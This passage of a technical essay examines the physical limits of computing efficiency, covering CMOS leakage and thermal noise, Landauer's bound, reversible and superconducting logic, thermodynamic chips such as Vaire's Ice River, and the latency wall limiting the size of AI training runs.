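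Transistors also lose energy while they are off, because a little current still leaks through them. At 10 billionths of an ampere per transistor and 0.65 volt, the 80 billion transistors of an H100 would waste 520 watts, most of the 700 watts that the chip can draw. Manufacturers avoided this with FinFETs, transistors whose control electrode wraps around a thin fin of silicon and shuts off the current better. At one leakage figure that Ho and colleagues cite for FinFETs, the same chip would waste about a hundredth of a watt.

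Switching energy grows with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage would save three quarters of the energy. But heat spreads out the electrons' energies, so at room temperature each 60-millivolt drop in the control voltage cuts the current through a conventional transistor by at most a factor of ten. Swanson and Meindl calculated that CMOS logic could in theory work at 36 millivolts. At that voltage, however, a transistor would pass only four times as much current when on as when off.

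A low voltage also slows the transistors, so each operation takes longer and more charge leaks away during it. Zhai and colleagues found that the total energy per operation was lowest at around 0.2 volt in the circuits they studied. Ho and colleagues cite another estimate, which puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volt because transistors also have to deliver enough current to switch quickly.

Thermal noise sets a separate minimum. The chance that noise flips a bit protected by an energy barrier E is roughly e^(−E/kT) per opportunity. At Landauer's bound, E = kT ln 2, the chance is one half, so the bit is useless. If a tenth of an H100's transistors switch in each of its 1.83 billion cycles per second, the chip makes about 5 × 10^26 switches in a year. Limiting errors to one a year requires E to be about 61 kT, or 2.5 × 10^-19 joule, which is 89 times Landauer's bound. Making errors a hundred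 times rarer adds less than 5 kT.

If each of the 240 gates per FLOP lost 61 kT, a chip could reach 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per joule. Blackwell Ultra is only 3.7 orders of magnitude below that. This limit applies to CMOS and is not a law of nature. In the double-well experiments, raising and lowering a high barrier took almost no work, whereas CMOS drains its charge abruptly and recovers none of the energy.

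Thermal errors do not yet determine the voltage of ordinary chips. *Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits* (Freitas, Massarelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the capacitance of circuits in the newest manufacturing processes at 3 × 10^-16 farad or more. At 0.7 volt, even the smallest such capacitance stores nearly 18,000 kT, about 290 times the energy needed to limit thermal errors to one a year. Leakage and the need for speed keep designers from lowering the voltage anywhere near the level at which noise would matter.

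### How much room CMOS has left

Ho and colleagues combined these losses into a model of the best possible CMOS chip. The energy per FLOP is

QN + cLNV².

The first term covers transistors and the second covers wires. Q is the heat per transistor switch, N the number of switches per FLOP, c the capacitance of a metre of wire and L the length of wire charged per switch. The estimate assumes that each switch charges one wire, and it uses a range for every quantity because nobody knows how far engineers can improve it.

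| Quantity | Best case | Worst case | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat per switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J | Earlier estimates for reliable, irreversible switching |
| Switches per 4-bit FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | A bare multiplier with a tenth of it active, or one with heavy overheads |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 F | 2 × 10^-10 F | A tenfold improvement, or none |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 nm | 190 nm | The smallest plausible transistors, or the industry forecast for 2037 |
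| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V | Low-voltage designs, or the industry forecast |

At the logarithmic midpoints of these ranges, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joule per FLOP. Ho and colleagues drew random combinations from the ranges and allowed for possible links between the quantities. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 4-bit numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude.

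To compare this limit with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of its precision, as the size of a simple multiplier does. A 16-bit operation then takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, and the limit for 16 bits is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. The H100 achieves 1.4 × 10^12, so a CMOS chip could be about 207 times more efficient, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times. They cite a doubling of GPU efficiency every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years.

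The CMOS limit assumes digital logic, information stored as electric charge, separate memory and processing, and no engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. It also assumes that circuits lose their charging energy at every switch. Optical links, computing inside the memory, or circuits that recover the charge could all exceed it. The estimate is optimistic in one respect, because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and omits the energy for fetching data from memory.

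The limit also implies a minimum price for computing. In 2023 an H100 sold for about $30,000, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If chips became almost free, most of the price of computing would be electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for at most about 10^22 16-bit FLOP under the central estimate, however cheap chips become. Cheaper electricity would raise that maximum.

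### Efficiency since 2023

Newer chips provide a check on the estimate. For Rubin, the 2026 successor to Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA gives figures for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 GPUs. That is 2,500 watts per GPU, including power for the rest of the site, so Rubin itself must be more efficient than the site as a whole. The last column of the table shows the limit from Ho and colleagues, adjusted for precision by their square rule, divided by each machine's efficiency.

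| Machine | Precision | FLOP per joule | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 16 bits | 1.4 × 10^12 | 207-fold |
| H100 (2022) | 8 bits | 2.9 × 10^12 | 410-fold |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 8 bits | 3.6 × 10^12 | 330-fold |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 4 bits | 1.1 × 10^13 | 440-fold |
| Rubin site (2026) | 16 bits | 1.6 × 10^12 | 180-fold |
| Rubin site (2026) | 8 bits | 7.0 × 10^12 | 170-fold |
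| Rubin site (2026) | 4 bits | 1.4 × 10^13 | 340-fold |

Three years after the H100, Blackwell Ultra is only 25% more efficient at 8 bits, whereas efficiency would have more than doubled if it had kept doubling every 2.7 years. The Rubin site's efficiency is 2.4 times the H100's after four years, compared with 2.8 times on that trend, even though the Rubin figure includes power that the H100's leaves out. Progress has been uneven but not clearly slower than before.

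Much of the advertised gain in efficiency comes from lower precision. The Rubin site using 4-bit numbers is almost five times as efficient as an H100 using 8-bit numbers, but half of that improvement, measured in orders of magnitude, would disappear at equal precision. Precision can't be lowered much further, since 4 bits can be halved only twice more.

The square rule predicts a fourfold gain each time precision halves, but the gains in the table range from about twofold to more than fourfold. The estimated room for improvement therefore depends on the precision chosen for the comparison. All the estimates still lie between 170-fold and 440-fold, a spread well within the model's uncertainty, and none of these machines is close to the CMOS limit.

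### Chips that use thermal noise

Some designers want to use thermal noise instead of suppressing it. Image generators and many statistical programs draw large numbers of random samples, and a digital chip needs thousands of transistors to imitate randomness. According to Freitas and colleagues at the start-up Extropic, the circuits that do this use about as much energy as circuits for addition. A small circuit that fluctuates by itself could replace those thousands of transistors.

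The Extropic team built and measured such circuits in an advanced process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Each had two or three linked inverters, the CMOS version of a NOT gate, running at about 0.14 volt. Thermal noise in a circuit this size is a few millivolts, but a neighbouring transistor responds noticeably only to changes of about 26 millivolts. Raising the supply voltage to about six times 26 millivolts increases the variance of the noise roughly tenfold. By adjusting other voltages, the team controlled how widely the outputs varied and how strongly they moved together, and the measurements matched the main features of their theory.

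The energy calculated from the fitted model is about 1.5 × 10^-17 joule per sample, with a new sample every billionth of a second. This is about 5,000 times Landauer's bound for one bit, and it excludes the energy used by the control circuits and amplifiers that a working computer would need.

Complete computers of this kind are less advanced. Extropic and MIT researchers designed one that could make some AI calculations up to 10,000 times more energy-efficient, according to IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026). They had only simulated it, and a commercial chip seemed years away. In September, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) claimed a more than hundredfold energy gain over GPUs for models designed for Z1, a chip the company had recently announced. The models resemble transformers, the networks behind most chatbots, and would run partly on Z1 and partly on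 conventional chips.

Z1T obtains its numbers by averaging random samples, and greater precision requires many more samples. For a random bit that is 1 half the time, 64 samples give the probability to within about one part in 16, but one part in 256 takes more than 16,000. At 1.5 × 10^-17 joule each, 16,000 samples would use nearly as much energy as one 8-bit operation on Blackwell Ultra. The samples and the operation are not equivalent, because one noisy bit can combine signals from many neighbours, but Z1T's energy advantage depends on how much imprecision a model can tolerate.

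Measured energy savings on larger machines vary widely. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) compares GPUs with two machines built from p-bits, which switch randomly between 0 and 1 with adjustable probabilities. It reports that the smaller machine used less than 2% of a GPU's energy to reach the same target, and that the million-p-bit machine used 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy than a GPU. Both comparisons leave out the fixed energy overhead of each run.

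Another approach uses continuous voltages. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) describes a circuit board with eight linked electrical oscillators, which was used to draw samples and invert matrices. The links between the oscillators represent the matrix, and its inverse can be worked out from the way their voltages fluctuate together. The researchers' company, Normal Computing, announced in 2025 that it had finished designing a chip for similar tasks and sent it for manufacture. Its engineers still had to find out how the random processes behaved in real silicon, according to TechRadar's *Normal Computing's new thermodynamic chip uses physics to cut AI energy costs*.

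In *Generative thermodynamic computing*, Whitelam (2025) used an ordinary computer to simulate an image generator driven by random thermal motion. The generator had 784 units to display an image and 512 hidden units. He let images of three handwritten digits dissolve into noise, then adjusted the links between units to make the reverse process as likely as possible. The generator turned noise into recognisable digits, though some came out inverted or mixed together. Whitelam also proved that this training minimises the heat released while the generator forms an image. He did not build the generator, and three digits are far too few to show how it would perform on a practical task.

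Landauer's bound applies to all these machines. In *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Non-Linear Electronic Circuits*, Freitas, Delvenne and Esposito (2020) developed models of noisy transistor circuits that obey the second law and used them to design a probabilistic bit. A circuit at the same temperature as its surroundings fluctuates without a power supply, so there is no minimum energy needed to generate a random value. But a computer has to record the value to use it, and erasing that record later releases at least kT ln 2 of heat for each random bit.

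The conversion from erasures to FLOP does not apply to machines that compute with noisy bits, because one random sample can replace the work of many digital gates. The 207-fold estimate for CMOS does not apply to them either, since it assumes digital logic. These machines still have to charge wires to pass signals between bits, although doing so at 0.14 volt takes one twenty-fifth of the energy needed at 0.7 volt.

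## Circuits that compute without erasing bits

Ordinary chips lose energy when their gates overwrite old results and when they charge and drain wires abruptly. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to undo every step, so Landauer's bound sets no minimum heat per operation. If the circuit also charges its wires slowly and then recovers the charge, it can lose much less energy per switch than the ½CV² lost in CMOS. However, such a circuit runs more slowly and needs more hardware.

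### The Toffoli gate

ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* explains that a reversible gate needs as many outputs as inputs, matched one to one. AND is not reversible because it has two inputs and one output. The Toffoli gate, named after the computer scientist Tommaso Toffoli, has three inputs and three outputs. It passes bits a and b through unchanged and flips the third bit, c, only if a and b are both 1.

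| Input a, b, c | Output a, b, c |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

All eight outputs are different, and applying the gate a second time restores the input.

The third output is a AND b if c starts at 0, and NOT (a AND b) if c starts at 1. Engineers can build any logic circuit from the second operation alone. Setting a to 1 and c to 0 makes the third output a copy of b. Toffoli gates can therefore do everything that an ordinary computer's gates do.

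An AND gate with two random inputs loses about 1.19 bits. A Toffoli gate computing the same function takes its three bits from one of four equally likely patterns (000, 010, 100 or 110) to one of four others (000, 010, 100 or 111, respectively). The entropy of the three bits is 2 bits before and after, so the surroundings need not gain any entropy and the minimum heat is zero. A machine that erases no bits can therefore perform any number of operations per joule without violating Landauer's bound.

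### Compute, copy, run backwards

Every AND gate built this way uses up a fresh bit set to 0 and keeps its inputs. A billion gates fill about a billion bits with intermediate results, and erasing those would release the heat that keeping them had avoided. Landauer knew that a machine could save its intermediate results, but thought this impractical because they would fill the memory.

Bennett's 1973 method clears a computation's intermediate results without erasing any bits. The machine computes the answer, copies it to a blank part of memory, then runs the computation backwards until the workspace is blank again. Works in Progress compares this to a hiker who walks back along the same path and removes every trace of the trip.

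Suppose a circuit must compute whether four bits a, b, c and d are all 1. It has three workspace bits and an answer bit, all initially 0. The table shows how the workspace and answer bits change when all four inputs are 1.

| Stage | Operation | w1 | w2 | w3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute | w1 becomes a AND b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | w2 becomes c AND d | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
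| | w3 becomes w1 AND w2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy | answer becomes w3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Run backwards | undo w3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | undo w2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | undo w1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each "undo" applies the same Toffoli gate a second time. The gate returns w3 to 0 whatever its value was, because w1 and w2 still hold the values that determine it. Resetting w3 without using w1 and w2 would erase a bit. The circuit takes seven operations instead of three, and ends with the inputs, the answer and a clean workspace.

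The inputs remain. If nobody needs them, the machine must either erase them or reversibly replace them with the answer. An adder that turns 3 and 5 into 8 loses information, but one that turns them into 3 and 8 does not, because subtracting 3 from 8 gives back the 5.

### Trading time for memory

The 1973 method only about doubles the number of operations, but it has to store all the intermediate results at once. A program that runs for an hour would need enough memory for everything it would normally have overwritten in that time. In 1989 Bennett showed how to use much less memory by repeating some of the computation.

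Divide a program into four equal segments and store a snapshot of the memory after each one. The machine can remove a snapshot only by running that segment backwards, which requires the snapshot before it. The simple method makes snapshots 1 to 4, then removes 3, 2 and 1. That takes seven segment runs and holds four snapshots at its peak. Bennett's method goes as follows:

1. Make snapshots 1 and 2, then remove 1.
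2. Make snapshots 3 and 4, then remove 3.
3. Make snapshot 1 again, use it to remove 2, then remove 1.

This takes nine runs, but the machine never holds more than three snapshots at once. The savings are larger for longer programs, because the machine can treat each segment in the same way. For a program of 1,024 segments, a designer can choose among several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Segment runs | Most snapshots held at once |
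|---|---|---|
| Keep every snapshot | 2,047 | 1,024 |
| 32 groups of 32 segments | 3,969 | 63 |
| Groups of four, nested five deep | 16,807 | 16 |
| Pairs, nested ten deep | 59,049 | 11 |

The computation in the second row uses a sixteenth of the memory and takes about twice as long. Bennett proved that any program that takes T steps and uses memory S has a reversible version whose memory grows only as S log T and whose running time grows as T^(1+ε). Here ε can be any positive number, though a smaller ε requires more memory.

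Real gates always lose some energy, so repeating operations increases the loss. An arrangement that performs 58 times as many operations as the original program saves energy only if each operation loses less than 1/58 as much energy as an operation in the original.

### Slow charging

Toffoli gates built like ordinary CMOS gates would still dissipate ½CV² of energy each time they switch. Reducing that loss requires a different way of charging the circuit's wires.

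Suppose a wire of capacitance C charges through a transistor of resistance R. Instead of connecting the wire suddenly to the full voltage V, the supply raises the voltage steadily over a time τ, much longer than RC. The charge CV then flows at a steady current CV/τ. A current I releases heat at a rate I²R, so the loss over the whole ramp is

(CV/τ)² × R × τ = (RC/τ)CV².

Halving the speed halves the energy lost per operation. The same was true of the bead in the laser trap, where the loss came from friction with the water instead of electrical resistance.

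A wire with a capacitance of 10^-15 farad, charged through a transistor with a resistance of 10,000 ohms, has an RC time of 0.01 nanosecond. With a 0.7-volt supply, switching the voltage suddenly releases 2.5 × 10^-16 joule as heat, while ramping it up over one nanosecond releases 4.9 × 10^-18 joule, fifty times less. This is still about 1,700 times Landauer's bound at room temperature, but no physical law prevents the designer from slowing the ramp further.

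Slow charging is fully effective only with reversible logic. If a transistor turns on while the voltages on its two sides differ, charge rushes through and the energy becomes heat, as in CMOS. To drain a wire slowly, the circuit must connect it to a voltage ramp that starts at the wire's present voltage, which depends on the bit the wire holds. A reversible circuit still has the information that produced the bit and can use it to select the right ramp. A circuit that has overwritten this information has to drain the wire abruptly.

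The power supply must also take back the charge. Designers use a resonator for this, usually a coil and a capacitance, with energy moving back and forth between them. A plain resonator produces a smooth wave, but logic circuits work better with a trapezoidal one, which rises steadily, stays flat while the next gates use the result, and falls steadily.

### Vaire's test chip

Researchers at MIT, including Michael Frank, built working reversible CMOS chips in the late 1990s. Frank had first been interested in AI but changed direction when he realised how much energy it would use (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Industry showed little interest in reversible computing because the energy per computation was already halving every 1.6 years as transistors shrank, according to *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI says initial tests show* (Kahn, 2025).

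The London start-up Vaire Computing now employs Frank and has built a test chip called Ice River. In May 2025 the company claimed a 50% energy saving, but the figure came from a simulation of the resonator alone, and no one had yet evaluated the chip. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes an August test in which the chip drew about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank says Ice River is the first physical chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip resonant supply.

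According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of an EE Times report, the chip uses an older 22-nanometre process and handles data at 500 megahertz. A conventional driver used 1.77 times as much energy as the resonator for a simple array of capacitors (a 44% saving for the resonator) and 1.41 times as much for an adder (a 29% saving). The simulated ratio was 2.

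Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, reported these ratios, so they are not an independent measurement. Before the test, Neal Anderson, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Kahn that a significant step would be to beat a conventional CMOS chip with a standard circuit style and conventional clocking, but Quantum Zeitgeist describes the test's baseline only as a standard driver that switches the voltage abruptly. If that driver powered the same reversible circuits, the comparison left out the energy that their extra gates use.

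Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. A second chip is meant to compete on power, performance and area. According to FirstPrinciples, Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and theoretical estimates suggest reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times more efficient than ordinary ones. That is 3.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.15 for a ratio of 1.41. According to Fanatical Futurist (2025), the company's road map puts the 4,000-fold gain 10 or 15 years away. t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (September 2026) still described the component as promising but in need of further demonstrators.

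### Superconducting registers

Superconducting circuits have reached much lower losses. Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025), in *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, moved bits around a 13-millimetre-long ring at 4.2 K. The ring contained 256 Josephson junctions, thin barriers that a weak enough current can cross without resistance. Each bit was a vortex of current that carried one quantum of magnetic flux, Φ₀, or about 2.07 × 10^-15 volt-second.

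A steady current I, shared equally among the N junctions, pushed the vortices round. Each time a vortex passed a junction, the current lost

IΦ₀/N.

The team could therefore calculate the loss directly from the current. The loss per shift falls below kT ln 2 when each junction carries less than about 20 billionths of an ampere. The vortices moved at such low currents only when the ring held more than nine of them, probably because they repel each other and so push one another past small obstacles. The loss per shift stayed below kT ln 2 as long as each lap took at least about 0.7 nanoseconds, which corresponds to at most 1.4 billion laps per second. At that maximum rate, the vortices travelled at about 6% of the speed of light.

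Moving a bit destroys no information, so the result does not violate Landauer's principle. The quoted loss is for moving one bit past one junction, so moving it all the way around the ring takes 256 times as much energy. The ring held at most 24 vortices in the published measurements, which puts neighbours about ten junctions apart, so moving every bit into the next one's place would take about ten of these shifts. The quoted loss covers only the ring, not its refrigerator. The ring also performed no logic.

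A second ring included 130 nSQUIDs, pairs of junctions designed for reversible logic. Each acts as a double well with a barrier that passing vortices raise and lower. This ring lost at least 16 times the bound per shift, while the plain ring lost less than the bound. Tolpygo and colleagues suspect that the vortices moved unevenly and met energy barriers where the nSQUID sections joined the ordinary ones. They call shifting below the bound a mandatory first step towards more complex reversible operations.

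### Logic at 4 kelvin

Adiabatic quantum flux parametrons already perform logic. Each stores a bit as the direction of a current in a superconducting loop. A slowly changing supply turns one energy minimum into two, so the current settles gradually into one direction. Johnson (2025), in *Progress towards high-density superconductor digital logic*, puts the energy per bit operation at about 10^-21 joule, 25 times Landauer's bound at 4.2 K. In 2025, engineers at Yokohama National University demonstrated a multiplier of this kind with 1,624 junctions and an energy of about 6 × 10^-19 joule per multiplication at one gigahertz.

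The usual gate in these circuits outputs the majority value of three inputs, an irreversible operation. The circuits lose little energy because they switch slowly, but Landauer's bound still applies to the information they discard.

Johnson lists an energy of 8 × 10^-20 joule for a 4-bit adder, compared with 8 × 10^-15 joule in a modern CMOS process. The advantage is about 100,000-fold before cooling and 100-fold after it, which implies that he allows about 1,000 joules of refrigeration for each joule of heat. An ideal refrigerator would need about 70. *A Superconducting Nanowire Binary Shift Register* (2023) mentions small coolers that draw about a kilowatt to remove tens of milliwatts at 4 K. A cooler that removes 50 milliwatts would use 20,000 joules for each joule of heat, which would cut the adder's advantage to about five-fold.

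Size is another obstacle. Johnson's examples of superconducting circuits have up to about a million junctions, and he thinks a new manufacturing process could achieve 100 million per square centimetre. By comparison, the Blackwell Ultra chip has 208 billion transistors.

### Errors, new data, leakage and the clock

**Errors.** A reversible machine has to correct errors, and correction is irreversible. Suppose it stores each bit three times and, when one copy disagrees, flips it back. Several damaged patterns then become the same correct one, and the record of which copy was wrong is a random value that the machine must eventually erase. If errors occur with a small probability p per operation, this record contains on average about

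p log₂(e/p)

bits per operation, where e is 2.718. At one error per million operations, the machine must erase at least one bit for every 47,000 operations. At room temperature this limits it to 1.6 × 10^25 operations per joule. With one error in 10^15 operations, it need erase only one bit per 20 trillion.

Errors therefore bring back a limit on operations per joule, though a very high one. To approach it, a machine must erase its check bits in a way that exploits the fact that they are almost always 0. A simple circuit that treats them as random would dissipate far more energy. An accidental bit flip also stops the machine from retracing its steps when it runs backwards, so the workspace no longer ends up blank.

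The ballistic computer, a reversible machine proposed by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli, is more vulnerable to errors than some other designs. It represents bits as frictionless balls, which compute by colliding. A tiny error in a ball's direction grows at every collision, so the calculation soon fails without correction. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the ballistic computer a spectacular example of a reversible machine, but regard later models as more realistic.

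A machine with a full memory has to erase something before it can store new data. At Landauer's bound, erasing a terabyte per second at room temperature takes only about 23 billionths of a watt. Moving the data through real wires takes much more power.

**Leakage.** Transistors leak for as long as the ramp lasts, so slowing down eventually wastes energy. If the leakage current is J, the loss per operation is about

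(RC/τ)CV² + JVτ.

The first term falls as τ grows and the second rises, so the total has a minimum, 2CV²√(RJ/V), at an intermediate τ. For a transistor that passes a million times more current when on than when off, this is about 250 times less than ½CV². A 4,000-fold saving would need an on/off current ratio of about 250 million. Cooling reduces leakage, and one proposed early use of these circuits is in the control circuits of quantum computers, which already have to run cold.

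The resonator that serves as the clock loses a fraction 2π/Q of its energy per cycle, where Q is its quality factor. To swing wires of capacitance C smoothly between 0 and a voltage V, a simple resonator needs CV²/8 of oscillating energy, while an abrupt supply loses CV² per cycle. The saving is therefore at most 4Q/π, or 25-fold for a Q of 20. A 4,000-fold saving needs a Q of about 3,100. Clocks can dominate the energy use of other low-power circuits too. The nanowire shift register stores about 3 × 10^-16 joule when it holds a 1, but each shift uses 8 × 10^-14 joule, mostly in the clock.

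### Whether it pays at useful speeds

Sceptics mostly accept the physics but doubt that the circuits will be economical. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, called the Ice River result exciting but told Science News that the method is slow and will take a long time to reach the mainstream. Designers can compensate for slow gates by using more of them, but this raises the cost. In the MIT chips of the 1990s, extra components and longer circuit paths offset part of the savings.

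If a reversible chip runs at half speed, each operation loses half as much energy and there are half as many per second, so the chip draws a quarter of the power. Two such chips do the work of one fast chip with half the electricity. But at the 2023 prices of an H100 and its electricity, the second chip would cost $30,000 and save $1,500 over five years. Buying it makes sense only if chips become much cheaper, or if an operator can buy more chips but cannot get more power. Running every computation backwards as well would double the number of operations, which cancels the energy saved by halving the loss from each one.

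Frank replies that conventional chips will run out of alternatives. In slides for Sandia National Laboratories, where he worked before joining Vaire, he argues that many apparent barriers to reversible computing have been overcome and that the remaining challenges are difficult but not insurmountable. In *Reversible Computing*, Frank (2021) called it the only future for general digital computing, on the grounds that the conventional approach is nearing hard thermodynamic limits. He now has a commercial interest in reversible computing, but Brian Tierney, a researcher at Sandia, also described the approach to Kahn as scientifically sound. Ho and colleagues estimate a further 207-fold gain for CMOS, which suggests that the alternatives may last for another two decades.

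Vaire's chief executive, Rodolfo Rosini, wants to address the speed problem differently, by building something closer to a GPU. Earlier designs tried to match ordinary processors, which carry out long sequences of steps. Neural networks consist largely of multiplications that can run in parallel, so many slow circuits can replace a few fast ones. The slow circuits also release less heat and can sit closer together, an advantage that grows in machines so large that heat can escape only through the surface.

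However, adding circuits does not reduce serial depth. A computation with a serial depth of a trillion takes about 17 minutes at one nanosecond per step. Slowing each step tenfold to save energy increases that to nearly three hours.

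## A training cluster and the delay of its signals

Companies train large AI models on clusters of many thousands of GPUs joined by cables and switches. The GPUs split most of the arithmetic among them, but some steps must happen in order, and at these steps GPUs wait for one another's results. The largest run that present methods would allow in three months would have nearly a trillion sequential steps. The size of such a run depends on latency, the delay between sending a message and its arrival. This delay includes time spent on switching and software as well as travel time.

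### Layers and updates

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a grid of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer predicts the next token. No layer can start on a token until the layer below has finished with it.

The model trains on text one batch at a time. In the forward pass, it predicts each token in the batch from the ones before it. In the backward pass, the computer works from the last layer to the first and calculates the gradient, which describes how each weight should change to improve the predictions. The computer then updates the weights and moves on to the next batch. Each update starts from the weights left by the previous one, so updates also have to happen in sequence.

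Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated how large a training run could become under these constraints. They treated a model as a stack of L blocks with two matrix multiplications each, because multiplying grids of numbers makes up most of the work. Each update requires 4L multiplications in sequence, 2L in the forward pass and 2L in the backward pass. A model with 100 blocks therefore needs 400 in sequence, however many GPUs share each one.

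### Four ways to split the work

Within an update, a company can divide the work in four ways.

| Method | What each GPU or group of GPUs handles | When results have to move |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A share of the batch, with its own copy of the model | Once per update |
| Tensor parallelism | A piece of each layer's weights | At every multiplication |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | When a token reaches a layer on another GPU |
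| Expert parallelism | Some of the alternative sets of weights, called experts, in each layer | When a token needs an expert on another GPU |

Expert parallelism applies to sparse models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but not to dense models, which use all of them.

A pipeline can leave GPUs idle. If eight GPUs hold successive layers and the whole batch moves through together, only one of them works at a time. The remedy is to cut the batch into m small pieces that follow each other through the pipeline. With p stages, the simplest schedule leaves each GPU idle for a fraction

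(p − 1)/(p − 1 + m)

of the time. For eight stages and 56 pieces, that is 11%. Newer schedules remove the gap almost completely by saving work that no other GPU is waiting for and doing it in the idle periods.

Large clusters work best when they combine several ways of dividing the work. If only the total network traffic of a dense model mattered, a cluster 16 times as large should have twice as many copies of the model, twice as many pipeline stages, and four times as many pieces per layer. With any combination, a token must still pass through every layer, and each update must wait for the previous one to finish.

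### The critical batch size

Larger batches reduce the number of updates needed to get through the same text. But the gradient from a batch is only an estimate, like an opinion poll, and beyond a certain size more tokens barely improve it. In 2018 McCandlish and colleagues proposed that one update on a batch of b tokens achieves a fraction

1/(1 + B/b)

of the improvement that an infinitely large batch would give. B is the critical batch size. At a tenth of B, an update achieves 9% of the maximum, and doubling the batch raises this to 17%, so about half as many updates are enough. At B itself, doubling the batch raises the figure only from 50% to 67%, and most of the extra arithmetic is wasted.

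B grows during training and is larger for better models, but researchers disagree about how quickly it grows with the computation spent on training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows as the sixth root of that computation, while DeepSeek's developers reported something close to the cube root. For a run that uses a million times as much computation, the sixth root allows batches 10 times as large and the cube root about 100 times.

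Later work relates B to the number of training tokens, D. *Power Lines* (2025) reports that B grows as a power of D, and quotes an earlier fit of

B = 22.91 × D^0.47.

*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also cites evidence that B grows mostly because of the larger number of tokens, D, rather than the larger model. If model size and training text grow in proportion, D grows as the square root of computation, so B grows roughly as the fourth root, which is between the two earlier estimates.

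All of these rules rest on fairly small runs. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used the fitted formula for up to 152 billion tokens, where it gives a critical batch of about 4 million. For 2,000 trillion tokens, the formula gives 360 million. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the research organisation Epoch AI extrapolated from other results and got 1.1 billion.

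### The latency wall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that a matrix multiplication on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, takes at least about 4.5 microseconds (millionths of a second), however small it is. Combining results over a network takes several microseconds more. They allowed a total of 9 microseconds for each multiplication, including the network delay, and assumed a dense model with 100 blocks and a batch of 4 million tokens. We can calculate the largest possible three-month training run from these figures in five steps.

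1. An update takes 400 multiplications of 9 microseconds each, or 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months is 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion updates.
3. At 4 million tokens per update, the model trains on 8.8 × 10^15 tokens.
4. A common rule for making the best use of computation is 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 4.4 × 10^14 parameters.
5. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2.3 × 10^31 FLOP in total.

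The run has a serial depth of about 880 billion multiplications. Adding GPUs would not allow a larger run in the same time, because each GPU would be idle for longer. Keeping every GPU busy makes each update take longer, so the run would have to be a ninth of the size.

Utilisation, the share of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity in use, starts to fall much earlier because bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, is limited. Like Blackwell Ultra, an H100 runs at full capacity only if it uses each number from memory in hundreds of operations. With 8-bit numbers, this requires multiplying square grids of about 900 rows and columns. When more GPUs share a multiplication, each works on smaller grids, and its arithmetic shrinks faster than the data it reads from memory. The limited bandwidth of the links between GPUs causes the same problem.

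In a simulation of three-month training runs on H100s, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain once runs exceeded about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Adding GPUs still speeds up training beyond that point, but if utilisation falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of their number, eight times as many GPUs do only four times the work. At the latency wall, adding GPUs no longer speeds up training.

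Both figures are far above past runs. Epoch AI's comparison implies that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run at the time, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The latency wall is about 46,000 times higher. Money and electricity would probably limit training before latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the cost of a 10^30 FLOP run at over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. A run at the latency wall would draw about 2,000 gigawatts for three months at the H100's peak efficiency of 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule.

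### What would move the limits

The maximum computation at the latency wall is proportional to

(b × duration)² / (L × delay)².

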